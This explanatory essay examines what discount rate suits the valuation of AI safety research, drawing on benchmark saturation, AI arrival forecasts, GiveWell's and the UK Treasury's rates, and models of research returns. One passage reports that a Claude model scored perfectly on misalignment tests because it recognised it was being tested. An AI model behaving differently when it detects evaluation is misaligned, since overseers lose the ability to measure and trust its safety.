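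Findings about particular models can go out of date much faster. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two generations of Google's Gemini models. In the 2.5 generation, the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, with an average score of 1.94 compared with 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, the larger models were slightly less sycophantic. The problem and the test still applied to the newer models, but a conclusion drawn from the 2.5 generation that size makes sycophancy worse would have been wrong for them.

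Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, which happens when the leading models all score near the top and the test can no longer tell them apart, and found high or very high saturation in 29. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which reviews these results, reports saturation rates of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. A benchmark can therefore saturate long before a student who starts a PhD at its release has finished.

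The number of saturated benchmarks depends on the method. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately use a wide margin of error, which is ten times the ordinary one for a test with 10,000 questions. When they used the ordinary margin, the benchmarks' ranking changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. They also note that saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. Their sample covers language-model tests in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

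Some safety tests still distinguish between newer models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran the same 40 scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, including by 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT. This supports the Center's reply, but only over a short period, because the older models were also from 2025.

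Other tests have stopped working as models have become more capable. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign "appears saturated". An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, got a perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was because the model had realised it was being tested. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri remained useful only because people kept working on it. In January 2026, Anthropic updated it with more realistic tests and 70 new scenarios.

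A larger change in how AI works could cause more trouble. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested ways of using earlier models to predict how well a new one will do on harder tasks, and suggests that these methods can fail when the new model brings a paradigm shift. The Center expected evaluations to be most robust in this situation.

Published safety benchmarks may also have less influence than their creators hope. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers. Those in industry relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks, and one developer did not know whether anyone had adopted theirs. Five interviews can't show how common this is. But if companies rarely use published benchmarks, how long they stay valid matters little.

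The clearest example of a method that carried over to later systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces the method from simple agents in toy environments to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. The essay argues that this supposed safety research greatly sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. If the essay is right, the early work had a large effect that may have been harmful, and a discount rate cannot correct for that because it changes the size of a benefit but cannot turn it into a harm.

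A short useful life does not always justify a negative discount rate. If every generation of models needs new tests, then tests built in 2026 and tests built in 2034 can be equally valuable, because each protects the people using AI at the time. Going out of date makes early work less valuable than later work only if later models matter more. A funder who cares only about the models of 2034 has little reason to pay for a benchmark before 2032 if it will stay useful for only two years, unless building it early teaches people how to build a better one for 2034.

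## How do forecasts of advanced AI change the rate?

Once AI systems can overpower humanity, or do all the safety research themselves, a year of a human safety researcher's work may be worth much less. Nobody knows when either will happen, so a model has to include the probability that neither has happened yet.

Let S(t) be the probability that such AI has not arrived t years from now, and let k be the fraction of its value that research keeps afterwards. The deadline then multiplies the time weight by

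S(t) + k(1 − S(t))

If k is 0, only research done before AI arrives counts, and the multiplier is S(t). If k is 0.2 and there is a 50% chance that AI has arrived, the multiplier is 0.6.

The simplest assumption is a constant arrival hazard, meaning that if AI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving is the same each year. With k at 0, a 5% hazard acts as a 5% discount rate, giving weights of 0.66 after eight years and 0.36 after twenty.

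Discounting for a hazard multiplies with discounting for other reasons. If a growing field justifies the Center for AI Safety's 20% rate, including a 5% annual hazard makes the weight after one year 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is a rate of 24%. The higher rate reduces the value of a career that starts today by 19%, and of one that starts in eight years by 46%.

### Forecasts do not give a constant hazard

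*Broad Timelines*, Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, collects several forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives AI that can match the best human experts at almost any intellectual task a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, which leaves 24% for later. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

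The table converts both forecasts into average yearly hazards.

| Forecast | Period | Chance AI has not arrived by the end | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | March 2026 to January 2029 | 72% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2033 | 37% | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | 2033 to 2037 | 24% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | 2037 to 2051 | 10% | 6% |
| Ord | 2026 to 2029 | 90% | 3.5% |
| Ord | 2029 to 2038 | 50% | 6% |
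| Ord | 2038 to 2126 | 10% | 1.8% |

Both hazards rise and then fall. A constant 5% hazard is close to Ord's forecast until 2038, but it implies only a 0.6% chance that advanced AI takes more than a century to arrive, compared with 10% in Ord's forecast.

The later fall makes sense because if AI still hasn't arrived in 2045, the problem was probably harder than the most confident forecasters thought. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an early model of when to spend money on safety research, uses a log-normal distribution, so its expected remaining wait also grows the longer the world goes without AGI.

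If research done after advanced AI arrives has no value, research done in eight years has a weight of about 0.33 on Kokotajlo's forecast and 0.65 on Ord's, equivalent to constant annual discount rates of 13% and 5%. So even Kokotajlo's forecast is not enough by itself to justify a 20% rate, though combining it with 25% annual growth in the field would bring the total to 30%.

Forecast dates for advanced AI have probably moved earlier since March. In November, the AI evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment moved many people towards earlier dates.

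Research takes time to have an effect, so some of today's work will also be too late. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, and sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by then, which leaves the book with 80% of its value. The time weight compares later work with today's, so both need this adjustment. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that pays off in January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, and one that pays off in January 2033 has a 37% chance. The weight for the four-year delay is therefore 0.37/0.72, or 0.51.

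### Average the weights, not the rates

Suppose a funder thinks discount rates of 0% and 40% are equally likely. Research eight years away has a weight of 1 if the rate is 0% and 0.017 if it is 40%, so its average weight is 0.51. A constant rate of about 8% would give the same weight. Using the average of the two rates, 20%, would give a weight of only 0.17.

| Years from now | Average of the two weights | Equivalent constant rate | Weight at 20% |
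|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 15% | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 8% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 3.4% | 0.012 |

The equivalent rate falls because the 40% scenario soon contributes almost nothing to the expected weight. By year eight its share is less than 2%, so waiting a ninth year reduces the expected weight by less than 1%.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made this argument about interest rates and long-term environmental projects. He averaged discount factors (time weights) and proved that the discount rate for the far future approaches the lowest one considered possible. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) points out that the uncertainty could equally be about a constant hazard.

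As *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains, Weitzman later showed that if the possible rates follow a gamma distribution, the rate at time t is α/(β + t), where α and β describe the distribution's shape. With α = 1 and β = 20, the average hazard is 5% today, as in the example above, and falls to 2.5% after twenty years and 1.25% after sixty.

This only works if the uncertainty is lasting. If a new coin toss each year chose between 0% and 40%, the expected weight would fall by exactly 20% a year.

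Weitzman also assumes that no possible rate is negative. The Center discusses people who favour −20%. A funder who thought −20% and +20% equally likely would value research eight years away at 2.2 times research today, and research twenty years away at 19 times. Even a 5% chance of −20% would make research in twenty years almost twice as valuable as research now. Anyone who includes a negative rate in the average therefore needs to decide first when it stops applying, or it will dominate the estimate.

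The discount rate also depends on the choice of unit. The calculation above values a research year today at 1 in both scenarios. If we instead valued a research year eight years from now at 1 in both, a research year today would be worth 1 in one scenario and 60 in the other, or about 30 on average, and the discount rate would be 35%.

In the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle, Martin Weitzman averaged present values and found that the discount rate should fall over time towards the lowest possible rate, while Christian Gollier averaged future values and found that it should rise towards the highest. *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) resolves the puzzle by weighting each scenario by the value of an extra unit of consumption in it, as well as by its probability. Both methods then give the same rate, which falls towards the lowest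 possible one.

For research, the corresponding question is how much good a year of work today would do in each scenario. Suppose it does three times as much good in the 40% scenario, perhaps because early researchers shape the field there. The weight at eight years then falls from 0.51 to 0.26, and the equivalent rate is 15%.

### Fewer people can prepare for an early deadline

Research today probably does more good if advanced AI arrives soon than if it arrives later. Cotton-Barratt points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have time to prepare for a late one. With diminishing returns, an extra year of work adds more when less work will be done in total before AI arrives.

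The report compares AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years after 2015 ("later"). If extra work doesn't affect how much others do, the value of work on the first scenario relative to the second is the product of three ratios:

(probability of soon / later) × (relevance of present work to soon / later) × (total work by the deadline for later / soon)

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which together make work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. But if work attracts more work in proportion to how much already exists, a boost to research is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so having less time doesn't make work on the early scenario more valuable. Their estimates then make work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable, because they thought late arrival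 much more likely.

These numbers are very uncertain. Estimates of the third ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warns that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The first ratio has changed a lot since 2015. On Ord's current forecast, the two periods are about equally likely. With that forecast and the other medians unchanged, both models would favour the early scenario, by roughly 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. Because the other estimates also date from 2015, the direction of this result is more credible than its size.

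An uncertain deadline also strengthens the growth argument for discounting. With a known deadline and no recruitment, the discount rate is zero. But if AI could arrive next year, this year's research might be in time when next year's would be too late, and it would add to a small total of research.

Suppose the total amount of research grows by 25% a year, returns are logarithmic, and the hazard of advanced AI arriving is a constant 5% a year. Each year of delay reduces the chance that a year of research is done in time by 5%. It also means the research helps only if AI arrives later, when the total is larger and an extra year of research adds less. The value of a research year is therefore multiplied by 0.95/1.25, or 0.76, with each year of delay. This gives a discount rate of 24%, whether or not growth compounds through recruitment.

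A funder who doubts that early researchers bring in later ones can therefore still justify a high rate, but only if advanced AI has a real chance of arriving soon. If it certainly won't arrive in the next ten years, the rate over those years returns to zero in the model without recruitment.

### Should funders bet on an early arrival?

Forecasts of advanced AI also affect models of how quickly funders should spend their money. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, earlier arrival leads to faster spending. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate is 5%, and with a median a century away, funders should spend nothing for fifty years.

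Cook and Corlouer arrived at much higher rates in 2022, partly because they assumed steeply diminishing returns to each year's spending. In the earlier model, funders can turn any amount of money into research instantly, and money left after AGI arrives still has value.

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers. The funder maximises

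∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. Q rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate. The last factor is a separate discount, set at 2% a year, for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

For a safety problem of medium difficulty, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% of capital a year if the median arrival date for advanced AI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. In most cases, following the best spending schedule raised the chance of success by 5 to 15% compared with spending only the interest.

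The results are now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the wealth counted in the estimate of starting capital was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and it disappeared within weeks of publication. The model needs about 40 inputs and assumes that the funder can't delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is its poor handling of research by outsiders.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

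There are several reasons to focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk of AI taking over is higher, so there is more risk to reduce. Safety researchers also have close links with today's leading companies, and they could lose the benefit of those links if governments or Chinese developers take the lead.

If advanced AI arrives later, funding and the number of people in the field have longer to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Researchers will also understand the problem better by then, and slower progress may give them a long period in which they can pay for help from AI systems.

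Preventing a later takeover may also be worth more than preventing an earlier one. The paper's two estimators valued a future without a takeover about 30 to 50% more highly for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden transition could leave a handful of people with extreme power. They admit that they might have reached the opposite conclusion on another day.

Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start immediately should focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early, while funders should focus on scenarios in which it arrives closer to 2035. Teaching school and university students seems much less useful if advanced AI arrives in 2027.

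These considerations also change the time weight. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, and compare research done now with research done in 2030, which can only help if AI arrives in 2035. If success is equally valuable and equally hard to influence in both cases, the 2030 research has a weight of 0.5. If success in 2035 is worth 40% more, the weight is 0.58. If researchers can also remove twice as much risk in the 2027 case, the weight falls to 0.41.

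Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on advanced AI arriving early. Founding a field or training students can take more than five years to produce results, but the benefits can be large enough to make up for the risk that they come too late. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Broad Timelines* accepts the wide range of arrival dates but still thinks most people should focus on the early ones.

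### When AI does part of the research

AI has no single arrival date and is already changing the value of research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and none of it was fully autonomous. The estimate is based on a sample of about 15,000 tasks, which Claude itself rated.

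The effect on human researchers depends on whether AI's work adds to theirs or frees them to do other things. Suppose AI does 26% of research. If people carry on as before and AI's work is additional, the total is larger and each human year adds less to it. If every project needs both AI and human work, AI lets people concentrate on the remaining 74%, so each can complete about 35% more projects.

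| How returns diminish | AI's work comes on top | AI frees people for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A human year is worth 26% less | No change |
| Square root | 14% less | 16% more |

If returns are logarithmic, tools that help everyone equally do not make a year of one person's work more valuable. Each person produces more, but the extra output from everyone else lowers the value of each unit by exactly enough to cancel the gain. Better tools are therefore a pure gain, and can justify a negative discount rate, only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically or crowding depends only on the number of people.

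AI can also bring the deadline closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the estimate includes other companies' models.

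Suppose AI doubles the speed of both safety research and AI development. Ten years of progress then takes five, and an established researcher gets the same amount of work done before advanced AI arrives. But a student who still needs six years of training would have had four years to contribute and now has none. AI can therefore reduce the value of a programme whose participants take a long time to train, even if it makes everyone more productive.

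It isn't clear how soon AI will be able to replace safety researchers. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which safety research often lacks. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met its standard for an employee. But AI's judgement about what to try next is improving. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude matched human researchers' judgement at difficult points in a project 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

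If AI becomes a good substitute for human researchers, money and human labour will need different discount rates. Forethought notes that a funder could hire as many equally skilled AI workers as it could afford. Saved money might then buy far more research than it does today, while a year of human research would be worth very little.

### Counting the deadline once

A modeller can account for a deadline in the discount rate or in the length of a career, but doing both may count it twice. The table gives the value of a research career that would otherwise last until year 60, assuming a hazard of 5% a year (an average wait of about twenty years) and no other reason for discounting.

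| Treatment of the deadline | Career starts now | Career starts in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% hazard in the time weight | 18.6 years | 12.0 years |
| Career ends in year 20, no hazard | 20 years | 12 years |
| Both | 12.5 years | 5.9 years |

The two treatments give similar answers here when used separately. Mistakenly using both reduces the value of the first career by a third and the value of the second by half, so it undervalues programmes for students the most.

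A model can count the arrival of advanced AI twice if it affects other inputs as well as the discount rate. The Center's models include the probability that a person still works in AI, and anyone who lowers it because AI might take researchers' jobs should leave that possibility out of the hazard. A modeller might likewise reduce a student's chance of finishing a doctorate because AI could arrive first. Cook and Corlouer avoid double-counting by including AGI only in p(t) and keeping their 2% discount for other risks, although they suggest raising the discount to allow roughly for someone else solving the research problem first.

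## What rates do other evaluations of research use?

Evaluations of charities, public spending and research mostly use rates between 3% and 12% a year. Kudymowa and Hu collected rates from governments, development banks and charities for their review of GiveWell, and the highest they report is 15%. The Center for AI Safety uses a higher rate than any of these, 20%, but applies it to research labour, whereas the other organisations discount income, health or money.

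### GiveWell's 4%

GiveWell's rate comes from a rough internal document, GiveWell (2020), which adds up three components:

- 1.7% because people will be richer later, so a given percentage rise in their consumption will do less for them;
- 1.4% for the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change stops the benefits from arriving;
- 0.9% for benefits that build on one another but don't appear in GiveWell's models, such as better nutrition and less stress.

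GiveWell gives no weight to impatience, whether on the part of donors or of the people they help.

The 4% applies mainly to future income, so its effect depends on how much of a programme's value comes from income. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* evaluates a programme that gives young children preventive drugs in the months when malaria is most common. In the December 2023 figures for Burkina Faso, $1 million produces about 81,000 units of value from preventing deaths and 15,000 from raising incomes. The income gains start after 12.5 years and last for 40. At 4%, those 40 years count as about 12 years of immediate gains. They would count as three years at 10%, and as about three months at the Center's 20%. The 20% rate would still reduce total value by only 15%, because the drugs prevent deaths almost immediately.

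The estimated value of treating children for parasitic worms is much more sensitive to the rate, since most of the modelled benefit is income they earn as adults. Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, reran GiveWell's model for one deworming charity, the SCI Foundation. At 4%, a donation did 13.5 times as much good as giving the money to poor households, compared with 11 times at 5% and 4.3 times at 10%.

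Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, also thought GiveWell had put too little work into its discount rate. GiveWell's 1.4% for upheavals was a judgement, and an earlier GiveWell document had used 0.5%. SoGive's own quick estimate for upheavals was 2.3%, including 1% for pandemics and 0.5% for nuclear war. Using this estimate and a small reduction for uncertainty about the rate itself, Joshi suggested an overall rate of 4.8%. The standard formula for discounting consumption gives 6.2% on GiveWell's assumptions, but it applies to gains in dollars, while GiveWell measures gains in percentages.

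Kudymowa and Hu recommended 4.3% instead of GiveWell's 4%, mainly because they expected faster economic growth. They also noticed an inconsistency that has a larger effect on the rate. GiveWell's models treat every doubling of income as equally valuable, but the calculation of the rate's 1.7% component assumes that a doubling is worth less to richer people. Applying the first assumption throughout would remove that component and leave a rate of 2.3%.

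In January 2026, The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three evaluations of their report. The second, *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), argues that the choice between 4% and 4.3% is not worth worrying about, because the right rates for different regions probably differ by more than that. Views within GiveWell also differed by more than that, as one of the two researchers who worked on the 2020 rate preferred 6%, although they considered 4% reasonable.

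GiveWell kept the 4% rate in its December 2023 malaria figures, a few months after the review. In its September 2026 overview of its methods (GiveWell, 2026), it announced a new benchmark and a lower bar for funding, but no new discount rate.

### Why development organisations use 10% or more

In 2022, Joshi put the World Bank's discount rate at 10 to 12%, and that of J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials, at 10%.

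J-PAL bases its rate on the social opportunity cost of capital, the return the money would earn in private investment. If private projects return 10% a year, a public project that returns 6% makes society poorer by displacing them. GiveWell instead starts from how much people value benefits at different dates. Kudymowa and Hu explain that the two methods would give the same rate in perfectly competitive markets, but the opportunity-cost method usually gives a higher one in practice. J-PAL chose the opportunity-cost method partly because there is little reliable data on how people in poor countries value the future.

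Opportunity cost is a less convincing basis for a charity's rate. Kudymowa and Hu expect that money GiveWell doesn't spend on one charity would go to another, rather than into a private investment such as a factory. Similarly, a foundation that funds a student course instead of a research grant gives up the value of the grant, so discounting the course's benefits at a private rate of return would not be a better way to account for that loss.

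Some of the variation between organisations has little to do with their circumstances. The US aid agency USAID recommended 12% in its general guidelines for cost-benefit analysis but 0% for its education programme. Many other organisations copy a rate from someone else, so a rate's popularity is weak evidence that it is right. According to Kudymowa and Hu, global health researchers have kept using 3% largely because two US expert panels recommended it, and the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship adopted GiveWell's 4%.

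### The UK's cut from 3.5% to 3%

HM Treasury used an opportunity-cost approach until 2003, then switched to one based on how society values benefits over time. It kept the resulting discount rate of 3.5% for more than twenty years. Some economists thought that rate was too high well before the recent review. For example, the consultancy Oxera argued in *A formula for success* (2020) that recent research could support 2.45%.

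*HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the Treasury published its formal response to the review that led to the 3% rate.

Freeman and Groom, who conducted the review, arrived at 3% by adding 1% for risk to a 2% rate for benefits that are certain to arrive. To get the 2%, they expected consumption per person to grow by 1.5% a year, instead of the 2% in the old calculation, and subtracted half a percentage point because the small chance of a severe economic disaster makes it worth saving more for the future. Their formula gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines.

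The 1% for risk is there because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least. Freeman and Groom recommend only 1.5% for projects that help most in a crisis, such as preparing for pandemics. Research to prevent an AI disaster might fit that description, although a department would have to persuade the Treasury to make an exception.

The cut in the Treasury's rate makes a modest difference to research. A benefit twenty years away now has a weight of 0.55, up from 0.50. Using the rate requires estimating when the benefits of research will arrive, which is often harder than determining the rate.

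### Medical research and the seventeen-year lag

The best-known estimates of the delay in medicine come from a series of British studies called *Medical Research: What's it worth?* The first, published in 2008 by Brunel University, the Office of Health Economics and RAND Europe, examined publicly and charitably funded research on cardiovascular disease and mental health. The researchers estimated patients' health gains from new treatments, put a money value on them and subtracted the cost of treatment. They credited part of the remainder to British research and compared that share with earlier research spending, assuming an average lag of 17 years.

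One series of studies of medical research reported internal rates of return. An internal rate of return is the discount rate at which a project's benefits equal its costs. The return from health gains was about 9% a year for cardiovascular research and 7% for mental health research. Wider benefits to the economy added about 30 percentage points, an estimate based on other studies. Later studies in the series estimated health returns of about 10% for cancer research, with a 15-year lag, and 7% for research on muscles and bones, with a 16-year lag.

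These returns are sensitive to the lag. As a rough illustration, suppose all the health gains from cardiovascular research arrive at once, 17 years after the spending. A 9% return then means £1 of research produces £4.33 of health. The return would be 16% if the same £4.33 arrived after ten years, and 6% if it arrived after 25.

At the Treasury's 3%, the £4.33 is worth £2.62 today. The Center's 20% is a rate for research labour and doesn't apply to patients' health. Using it here would reduce the value to 10p and make the research look like a waste of money.

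A long lag makes medical research less valuable in absolute terms, but it doesn't affect the research discount rate if the lag stays constant. A study that starts next year will then help patients a year later than one that starts now, whether the lag is two years or 17.

### Returns to innovation

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, 2020) estimates the return to research and development across the whole US economy. It compares what the country spends on research and development with how fast its income per person grows, rather than tracing individual discoveries to their effects.

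Suppose that a country with national income y spends x on research and development in one year, and that this raises income by a fraction g permanently. The extra income is worth gy/r at a discount rate of r, so each dollar of research produces benefits worth

(g/r) ÷ (x/y)

With growth of 1.8% a year, research spending of 2.7% of income and a 5% discount rate, each dollar of research spending returns $13.30. The return would be about $22 at a 3% discount rate and $6.70 at 10%. If the extra income took ten years to appear, the return at 5% would fall to about $8.

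The simplest version credits research with all growth in income per person, which is generous. Jones and Summers then allow for other investment, delays and further complications, and find it hard to get the return below $4 per dollar even with conservative assumptions.

Jones and Summers assume that the gains are permanent, but many economists who study companies' research assume that knowledge loses value over time, conventionally by 15% a year. Suppose a project starts to pay off after 15 years and then produces $1 a year forever. At a 3% discount rate, it is worth about $21 today. If its benefits shrink by 15% a year once they begin, it is worth only $3.60. Removing the 15-year delay would raise that to $5.60, so in this example depreciation matters much more than delay.

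The 15% depreciation rate for companies' research is a poor guide to how quickly research loses value to society. A company's discovery becomes less profitable when competitors copy it, but the competitors' customers still benefit. It can also become less profitable when someone improves on it, but the improvement may depend on the original. An evaluator who applies this rate to publicly funded research may therefore greatly underestimate the benefits.

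### Rethink Priorities' model of research projects

Rethink Priorities (2023) takes a different approach in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Part of the model estimates the value of research into better health and animal welfare programmes. The user enters the chance that a project finds an improvement and that someone adopts it, the amount of money that would move to the better programme, and how much more good the money would do there. The model counts the cost of the research as the good the same money could have done if spent directly on programmes.

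Suppose a $200,000 study has a 10% chance of moving $10 million from an existing programme to one that does 50% more good per dollar. The expected gain is worth $500,000 of spending on the existing programme, or $300,000 after subtracting the study's cost.

The published overview describes no discount rate for research projects, so a user who expects the money to move in five years would need to include the delay separately. At GiveWell's 4%, the $500,000 would shrink to about $411,000 and the study would still be worthwhile. At 20%, it would shrink to $164,000, less than the study costs. A rate of about 4% is more appropriate here because the benefit is a better programme for people or animals. A 20% rate would need a reason to think the improvement itself will become much less useful within those five years.

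### Are 4% and 20% compatible?

Someone can accept both rates without contradiction. Jones and Summers's formula can be extended to show how. Suppose that income keeps growing at 1.8% a year, but the number of researchers needed to maintain that growth rises by a fraction n each year. Each researcher then contributes a smaller share of the growth, although the economy that benefits is larger. If an extra researcher contributes as much as the average one, a research year starting next year has a weight of

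1.018 / (1.05 × (1 + n))

where 1.05 comes from the 5% discount rate on income.

| Growth in the number of researchers | Research discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 22.4% |

A funder who discounts income at 5% can therefore discount research years at 22%, and almost all of the difference comes from the growth of the field. If the field stops growing, the research discount rate falls below the rate on income. Jones and Summers did not make this calculation themselves. It holds only if the field's growth reduces what each person contributes, which isn't always the case, as the models of research with a deadline showed.

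Comparisons between organisations also depend on the unit being discounted. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2026), a summary of the Unjournal evaluations by Kevin Kuruc, Julian Jamison and colleagues, reports a criticism on this point of GiveWell's 4% rate, which would be equivalent to over 7% for gains in dollars.

The gap is much larger for research. With logarithmic returns and a field growing by 25% a year, a research year loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. But a 1% increase in the field's effort is equally valuable at any date, because a later increase takes more people. A 20% discount rate on research years is therefore equivalent to a 0% rate on percentage increases in the field's effort. If the Center had measured its programmes' benefits as percentage increases, it could have made the same assumptions and reported no discounting.

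Money also needs its own discount rate. Suppose a funder can earn 5% a year on savings and researchers' pay doesn't change. By waiting a year, the funder can buy 1.05 research years instead of one. At a research discount rate of 20%, those 1.05 years are worth 0.84 of a research year today, so spending now is better. At 4%, they are worth 1.008 research years, so waiting is slightly better. The break-even research discount rate is about 4.8%.

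Health economists have a similar problem, known as the postponement paradox. If they discount costs faster than health benefits, delaying a programme always makes it look more cost-effective, so it never seems best to start. Kudymowa and Hu aren't persuaded that costs and benefits must therefore be discounted at the same rate, because the monetary value of health probably rises over time and nobody has postponed a programme forever. Similarly, a low research discount rate can make it look best for a research funder to save forever, unless the model includes an end date or rising costs.

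### Reasons a model may already include

The Center's models have no separate term for the size of the field, so they can account for crowding only through the discount rate. Other models calculate the effect of crowding directly. If such a model assumes logarithmic returns and 25% annual growth, a research year eight years from now is already worth 0.168 times as much as one today. Applying the Center's 20% rate as well reduces this to 0.028, which undervalues the later research sixfold. An analyst who adds QARYs to such a model would need to remove the discounting from them first.

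Counting attrition twice causes a smaller error. Suppose 5% of a programme's participants leave research each year. Their expected work in eight years is then 66% of what it would be if everyone stayed. With the 20% discount rate, that work has a weight of 0.111. If the analyst also raises the discount rate to 24% to allow for departures, the weight falls to 0.074, which is a third too low.

Depreciation is easier to get wrong, because putting it in the discount rate can reverse its effect. Suppose people will use safety research in ten years, and each result loses 15% of its usefulness a year after completion. By then, a result completed today will keep 20% of its usefulness, while one completed in eight years will keep 72%. Considering depreciation alone, the later result is worth 3.7 times as much. An analyst who treats the 15% as a discount rate would instead value the later result at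 about a quarter of today's.

When people use research continuously, the 15% belongs in the estimate of how long each result stays useful, because it reduces the value of early and late results equally.

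## When does the rate change which programme comes first?

A funder choosing between programmes needs the right ranking more than the right totals. If a higher discount rate halves every estimate, the funder should still pay for the same programme. The ranking can change only if the rate shrinks some estimates by a larger proportion than others, which depends on when each programme's benefits arrive.

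### Programmes with the same timing

Let a(t) be the research that programme A adds per dollar t years from now, before discounting, and let b(t) be the same for programme B. Suppose A adds c times as much as B at every date. Then

∫ a(t)(1 − r)^t dt ÷ ∫ b(t)(1 − r)^t dt = c

Both integrals contain the same time weights, so the discount rate cancels from the ratio. If two summer courses take students of the same age and one produces twice as many researchers per dollar, that course is twice as cost-effective at a discount rate of 4%, 20% or −20%. The weights also cancel if the rate changes from year to year.

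### The crossover rate

Now suppose B's benefits follow the same pattern as A's but are k times as large and come d years later. B is then worth k(1 − r)^d times as much as A. The two are equal at the crossover rate

r* = 1 − k^(−1/d)

B wins below this rate and A wins above it.

For example, suppose a student course produces three times as much research per dollar as a grant to working scientists, but six years later. The crossover rate is 16.7%. The grant is worth 27% more than the course at the Center for AI Safety's 20% rate, but the course is worth 2.3 times as much as the grant at GiveWell's 4%.

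| Size of the later benefit (k) | 2 years later | 6 years later | 8 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | −41% | −12% | −9% |
| 2 times | 29% | 11% | 8% |
| 3 times | 42% | 17% | 13% |
| 5 times | 55% | 24% | 18% |
| 10 times | 68% | 32% | 25% |

A programme whose benefits are both later and smaller than another's can rank first only at a negative discount rate, which someone might use because they expect research to become much more useful.

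The formula assumes a horizon long enough that the delay doesn't push any of B's benefits past the date when research stops counting. Suppose the grant supports one research year annually from now on, and the course supports three annually from year six. If research stops counting after twenty years, the crossover rate falls only slightly, to 15.9%. If it stops counting after ten years, the crossover rate is 5.5%, because the course then has only four years of benefits to offset its late start.

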